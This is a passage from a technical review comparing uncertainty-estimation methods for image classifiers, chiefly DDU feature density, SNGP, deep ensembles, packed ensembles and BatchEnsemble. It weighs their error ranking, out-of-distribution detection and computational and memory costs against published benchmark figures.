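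By contrast, the method rankings for regret and abstention were almost identical under the log loss, with a correlation of 0.96. This agreement is largely due to the data. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up about 69 percent of the total loss, and ranking the images by regret gave almost the same order as ranking them by total loss. On Treeversity#6, a set of tree photographs, regret made up only 23 percent of the total loss for networks trained on the full spread of human labels, and the correlation between the two method rankings fell to 0.25.

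DDU did fairly well in these results. Its density ordered images for abstention slightly better than its softmax output did, at 0.311 against 0.340 under the 0/1 loss. Its ranking against the ensemble and SNGP depends heavily on the score used. When Paplhám and colleagues replaced those methods' epistemic estimates with the ambiguity in the predicted probabilities, the ensemble improved from 0.616 to 0.278 and SNGP from 0.931 to 0.351. The epistemic estimates probably did badly under the 0/1 loss because they are zero whenever all the members or samples pick the same class, which leaves many images tied.

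The abstention and regret tests used only images from the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. Density can evidently be a decent guide to errors on familiar data, where an image with unusual features is often also hard to classify. These tests don't show whether it is still a decent guide when images are corrupted.

### Specialist image collections

Density did much worse when Paplhám and colleagues compared fifteen methods on eight smaller datasets from fields such as microscopy, plankton research and tree identification. Each dataset has several human labels per image. The researchers fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on these labels and tested whether the methods could recognize images from the other datasets in the collection as OOD.

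On average, DDU was the best OOD detector, with an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.793 for SNGP and 0.790 for the ensemble. But it was fourteenth at ordering regret. Its average score under the log loss was 0.949, little better than a random order, while SNGP scored 0.553 and the ensemble 0.513. The contrast was sharpest on a dataset called MiceBone:

| Method | OOD detection, AUROC | Regret, log loss | Abstention, log loss |
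|---|---|---|---|
| DDU | 0.974 (1) | 1.184 (15) | 1.313 (15) |
| SNGP | 0.715 (4) | 0.322 (1) | 0.232 (1) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.655 (6) | 0.387 (5) | 0.276 (5) |

DDU was the best of the fifteen methods at recognizing foreign images but the worst at deciding which predictions to withhold. Its scores above 1 mean a random order would have worked better. As with CIFAR-10H, the images used to measure regret and abstention were ordinary test images, so density can rank errors badly even without a shift.

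DDU's poor ranking of errors comes from its density, not its classifier. Paplhám and colleagues also tested weighted sums of each method's two uncertainty estimates, which for DDU are density and a score from the softmax output. They measured how far each method remained from the best possible trade-offs between loss, regret and the number of accepted images, again with 0 for the best result and 1 for a random order. On MiceBone, DDU's best weighted sum scored 0.16, close to the ensemble's 0.13. This was only 7 percent better than the better of DDU's two estimates used alone, so nearly all of the performance must come from the softmax score.

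Poor density estimates may explain some of the failure. The ResNet-18 in these tests produces 512 features, but one of the eight datasets has only about 250 images outside its test set and another has about 3,900. The networks also started from weights trained for a different purpose. A rough density estimate may be enough to tell bone from plankton, but ranking errors requires distinguishing between images from the same source. The kind of training labels also mattered, since DDU rose to ninth on regret when the networks trained on one label per image. Its average score was then 0.884, against 0.820 for the ensemble.

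### When density should help

Density should help rank errors when a shift moves inputs away from all the training data and the classifier makes more mistakes the further they move. In the two-feature example, suppose the second class moves by (−8, 0), past the other class, to a center at (−6, 0). The classifier now gets nearly all of these inputs wrong, yet the softmax entropy at the center is only about 10⁻⁹, lower than before the shift. The log density falls by 8, which correctly marks these inputs as more uncertain.

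Mukhoti and colleagues prove a more general result about such failures in Proposition 5.2. If two images have the same entropy under an ensemble's averaged prediction, but the members disagree more about one of them, then at least some members, taken alone, must give that image the lower softmax entropy. In the earlier example of two networks choosing between "cat" and "dog", a single network's entropy is 0.69 when both are undecided but 0 when they confidently disagree. A user with only one of these networks would need some other signal to notice the disagreement.

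There is some evidence that density can supply that signal. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on 10, 20 and 100 percent of CIFAR-10 and averaged three scores over the test images:

| Share of training data | Log density | Ensemble disagreement | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1,715 | 0.457 | 0.319 |
| 20% | −1,290 | 0.225 | 0.231 |
| 100% | −325 | 0.048 | 0.275 |

As the training set grew, density rose and disagreement fell, while softmax entropy showed no steady trend. Mukhoti and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between low density and disagreement, calculated from only these three pairs of averages. This is evidence that low density indicates a model has seen too little data overall, but it doesn't show that density identifies the individual images the model will get wrong.

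A classifier always mislabels inputs from new classes, but corrupting an input doesn't always harm the prediction. A drop in feature density alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a corruption is harmful.

A sample of labeled images from the new conditions can show whether density ranks errors. If the error rate rises steadily as density falls, density is worth using for ranking. If the error rate stays flat, density is useful only for detecting shift. With labels, a user could also combine density with softmax entropy. On CIFAR-10H, the best weighted sum of DDU's two estimates came 17 percent closer to the optimal trade-offs than the better of the two alone, compared with a typical gain of 6 percent for the fourteen methods. However, Paplhám and colleagues chose the weights on the test images, so the 17 percent gain is an upper limit on what a user could gain from a weighted sum.

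## How much computation is saved, and against what

The main argument for using DDU instead of a deep ensemble is that it takes less computation. In the one independent timing, DDU took about twice as long to train as an ordinary softmax network and about a third longer to run. An ensemble of five networks would take longer still. But softmax entropy needs less computation than either method, and for some tasks it works better than density. The saving also depends on the number of classes. On ImageNet, DDU's covariance matrices take up far more memory than a whole ensemble.

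### Measured running times

Postels and colleagues timed a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 using a single V100 graphics card. They did not time an ensemble, so the last row gives the softmax times multiplied by five. All times are in milliseconds per image.

| Method | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| DDU | 2.26 | 0.49 |
| SNGP | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten samples | 1.13 | 5.17 |
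| Five-member ensemble (calculated) | 5.70 | 1.80 |

By this arithmetic, DDU saves a factor of about 2.5 in training and 3.7 in inference. Multiplying by the number of networks is a fair approximation. In *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022) measured a four-member ensemble at 3.9 times the training time and 3.7 times the inference time of a single network. The DDU figures are less certain. Postels and colleagues list the same two times for DUE, next to a citation of the DDU paper, so one row may be a copy of the other.

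At these speeds, training for 350 passes through CIFAR-10, as DDU's developers did, would take 5.5 hours for softmax, 11 hours for DDU and 28 hours for five networks. A billion predictions would take 100, 136 and 500 hours respectively. For a heavily used model, inference time therefore matters much more than training time.

Most of DDU's extra training time presumably comes from spectral normalization, because fitting the Gaussians takes only one more pass through the data, or about 18 seconds at the softmax inference speed. Postels and colleagues estimate that normalization needs about as much arithmetic as running the layers on one additional image per batch. With 128 images in a batch, that adds less than 1 percent to the arithmetic, yet the measured training time doubled. Graphics cards handle many small operations inefficiently, which may explain the difference, and a better implementation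 might reduce it.

At the speeds in the table, DDU takes twice as long to train as one ordinary network, so training three ordinary networks would take only 1.5 times as long as training DDU. That is less than the threefold speedup over a three-member ensemble that DDU's developers, Mukhoti and colleagues, report for active learning. They give that figure because the ensemble has to train three networks after every round of labeling.

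In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) timed predictions on Pascal VOC photographs. A prediction took 876 milliseconds with an ensemble of three networks, 264 with DDU and 275 with plain softmax. DDU can't really be faster than softmax, since it runs the same kind of network and also computes a density. The gap is larger than the reported variation of about 3 milliseconds, so something else must have affected the timings. They still suggest that computing the density adds little to the running time of a large segmentation network. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that slow methods cannot meet a real-time limit of about 200 milliseconds, but DDU missed that limit too.

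### How the cost grows with the number of classes

Postels and colleagues' timing is a poor guide to larger problems because they had ten classes and reduced the features to 100 numbers. DDU stores a covariance matrix for each class, which makes K × d² entries for K classes and d features. To score an image, DDU multiplies the difference between the image's features and each class mean by the inverse of that class's matrix, which takes about K × d² multiplications even if the inverses are computed in advance.

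The table shows what this means for three common settings. Laurent and colleagues provide the figures for running the networks, and the other figures are calculated.

| Setting | Covariance entries | Memory at 32 bits | Multiplications for scoring | Multiplications for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 640 features | 4.1 million | 16 MB | 4.1 million | 5.95 billion |
| CIFAR-100, 640 features | 41 million | 164 MB | 41 million | 5.95 billion |
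| ImageNet, 2,048 features | 4.2 billion | 17 GB | 4.2 billion | 4.09 billion |

Scoring adds less than 0.1 percent to the arithmetic with ten classes, but doubles it with 1,000. The 25.6 million weights of the ResNet-50 in the ImageNet row take up about 0.1 GB, so the matrices need about 160 times as much memory as the network and 33 times as much as five networks.

On ImageNet, DDU would still need fewer multiplications than a five-member ensemble, 8.3 billion against 20.5 billion. But this count understates DDU's running time, because the processor has to read all 17 GB from memory to score even one image. Scoring images in batches spreads that read over many images, but a camera system that has to process each frame as it arrives can't do this.

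There are several ways to reduce the cost:

- Covariance matrices are symmetric, so storing only half of each one cuts the memory to 8.4 GB. Storing a triangular factor of the inverse also halves the multiplications, and neither change affects the score.
- A single covariance matrix shared by all classes needs 17 MB, plus 8 MB for the class means. Scoring then takes about 6 million multiplications. This does change the score. The results of Müller and Hein suggest that it would improve near-OOD detection on ImageNet, but it made DDU much worse at near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10.
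- Reducing the features from 2,048 to 256 cuts the cost by a factor of 64, to 262 MB and 66 million multiplications. ImageNet's 1,300 or so images per class would then also be enough to estimate matrices of full rank. The risk is that the reduction discards the features that would have revealed a new class.
- Scoring an image only against its predicted class cuts the multiplications by a factor of 1,000, but all the matrices have to stay in memory.

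### Softmax entropy as the cheaper option

Feature-density methods need more computation than softmax entropy and have usually been worse at ranking errors under gradual shift. Even a better implementation than that of Postels and colleagues would have to make up an 11-point deficit on corrupted CIFAR-10 images to justify any extra computation.

SNGP makes better use of computation for this task. It took 22 percent longer to run than softmax and gained 5 points on the same images, while an ensemble of ten networks gained 7. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, SNGP gained less than 3 points and the ensemble gained 6. These gains may not carry over to larger datasets, since softmax ranked errors better than SNGP at most severities in the ImageNet benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues.

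Feature density is most likely to justify its extra computation and storage in far-OOD detection with few classes. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, it beat softmax by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10, where the matrices are small. On ImageNet, temperature scaling helped at least as much as density and requires storing only one number.

Density detected near-OOD inputs better than softmax on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet, so a user with 1,000 classes would have to store 17 GB of matrices and would get a worse detector.

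### Keeping both outputs

A single run of the network gives a DDU user both density and entropy. Density can flag images that may come from outside the training distribution, while entropy ranks predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. The developers' advice not to trust the entropy of flagged images may be too strict under gradual shift, when the classifier still gets many of those images right. It would be worth checking on labeled examples whether entropy still works for these images.

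Mukhoti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the "99% quantile" of the training densities, which presumably means flagging the 1 percent of training images with the lowest density. Their sample code, as printed, reverses the comparison and flags high-density images instead.

Checking false alarms may also be a bigger burden than running the computation. Suppose the threshold flags 1 percent of ordinary images and 80 percent of foreign ones. If 200 out of 10,000 images are foreign, it flags 160 of them along with 98 ordinary images. If only 20 are foreign, it flags 16 of them and about 100 ordinary images, so most of the flagged images are false alarms.

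### Packed ensembles

Feature-density methods can be compared with Packed-Ensembles as well as standard deep ensembles. Laurent and colleagues developed Packed-Ensembles, which fit several narrow networks into one. In a typical version, each of four members is half as wide as the original network. Each member then has a quarter of the weights in each layer, so the four together are about as large as one ordinary network. The members share no weights, but a graphics card can run them all in one pass.

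The saving in practice is smaller than you would expect from the number of weights. Laurent and colleagues timed four-member ensembles of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100, using an RTX 3090 graphics card. The table shows how many times longer each method took than a single network, with numbers stored at 32 or 16 bits. BatchEnsemble is another efficient method, in which the members share most of their weights.

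| Method | Training, 32-bit | Inference, 32-bit | Training, 16-bit | Inference, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed ensemble | 4.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| BatchEnsemble | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

At 32 bits, the packed ensemble took longer to train than the deep ensemble. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to the software for grouped convolutions, the operation that keeps the members separate. At 16 bits, the packed ensemble took 2.3 times as long as a single network to train and 1.7 times as long to run. The corresponding figures for DDU in the test by Postels and colleagues were 2.0 and 1.4. The two groups used different graphics cards and code, so the comparison is rough, but on these figures DDU has only a small speed advantage.

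The benefits are also similar in size. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, that each method's developers reported over a single softmax network. All the networks are ResNet-50s, and the AUROC is for detecting SVHN.

| Method | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDU | −0.1 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +6.0 |
| Packed ensemble | +0.8 | +3.3 | +2.9 | +3.8 |

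The packed ensemble gained more than DDU on everything except detection on CIFAR-100. It also lowered the calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 0.031 to 0.008, although temperature scaling might have achieved much of that. The two papers use different baselines, so these gains can't show which method is better, but they do show that the packed ensemble is a serious alternative on small images for a user with DDU's compute budget.

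The evidence is weaker on ImageNet. Laurent and colleagues reported large gains in detecting unfamiliar textures and objects, but *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) calls the results of Packed-Ensembles with a ResNet-50 "underwhelming". The paper suggests this is likely because a ResNet-50 has less spare capacity on ImageNet than on small datasets, so dividing it up does more harm.

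A later test by the method's own developers supports the same conclusion. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) compared ensembles of vision transformers on ImageNet. At a 5 percent error rate, a single network could label 64.2 percent of the images automatically, a packed ensemble 62.0 percent and a deep ensemble of three networks 67.6 percent. The packed ensemble was also worse than the single network at both near-OOD and far-OOD detection. These results are more believable because Lafage and colleagues had reason to want their own method to do better.

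### BatchEnsemble

In each layer, BatchEnsemble's members share one weight matrix, and each member multiplies it entry by entry by an adjustment defined by two vectors. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four members add only 4,096 numbers to the 262,144 shared weights. This saves a lot of memory, but every member still has to process the image, so inference took two to three times as long as for a single network.

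On images, BatchEnsemble's members may be too similar to be worth running. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble closely matched a single network in accuracy, calibration and OOD detection. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that each member's own adjustments are small and that training mostly changes the shared weights, so the members make nearly the same predictions.

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that on tabular data and time series, BatchEnsemble's uncertainty estimates were comparable to a deep ensemble's, including under shift. The method may therefore be worth trying on those kinds of data, but it is a poor substitute for an ensemble on images.

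### Two networks for the price of DDU

The simplest comparison at similar computation is between DDU and a smaller deep ensemble. At the speeds Postels and colleagues measured, two ordinary networks would take 2.28 milliseconds per image to train, almost the same as DDU's 2.26, and 0.72 milliseconds to run, compared with DDU's 0.49. The tests described above compared DDU with ensembles of three to ten networks, so they don't show whether it beats an ensemble of two.

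An ensemble of small networks can take much less time than this arithmetic implies, because a single small network leaves most of a graphics card idle. *TabPack* (2026) reports that running 64 small tabular networks stacked together was far faster than running them one after another or as separate processes.

A cascade can also reduce the computation needed to run larger ensembles. The 2023 paper on early-exit cascades proposes running one network first and using the others only when its uncertainty is close to the threshold for accepting a prediction. If a tenth of the images need all five networks, the average is 1.4 network runs per image, which takes about 0.50 milliseconds at the speeds above, almost the same as DDU.

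A cascade does not reduce the computation needed to train the five networks, and images that need all five still take the full time to process. It also relies on the first network's uncertainty estimate to decide which images to pass on, so if that network is confidently wrong about an image unlike the training data, the other four are not run on it.
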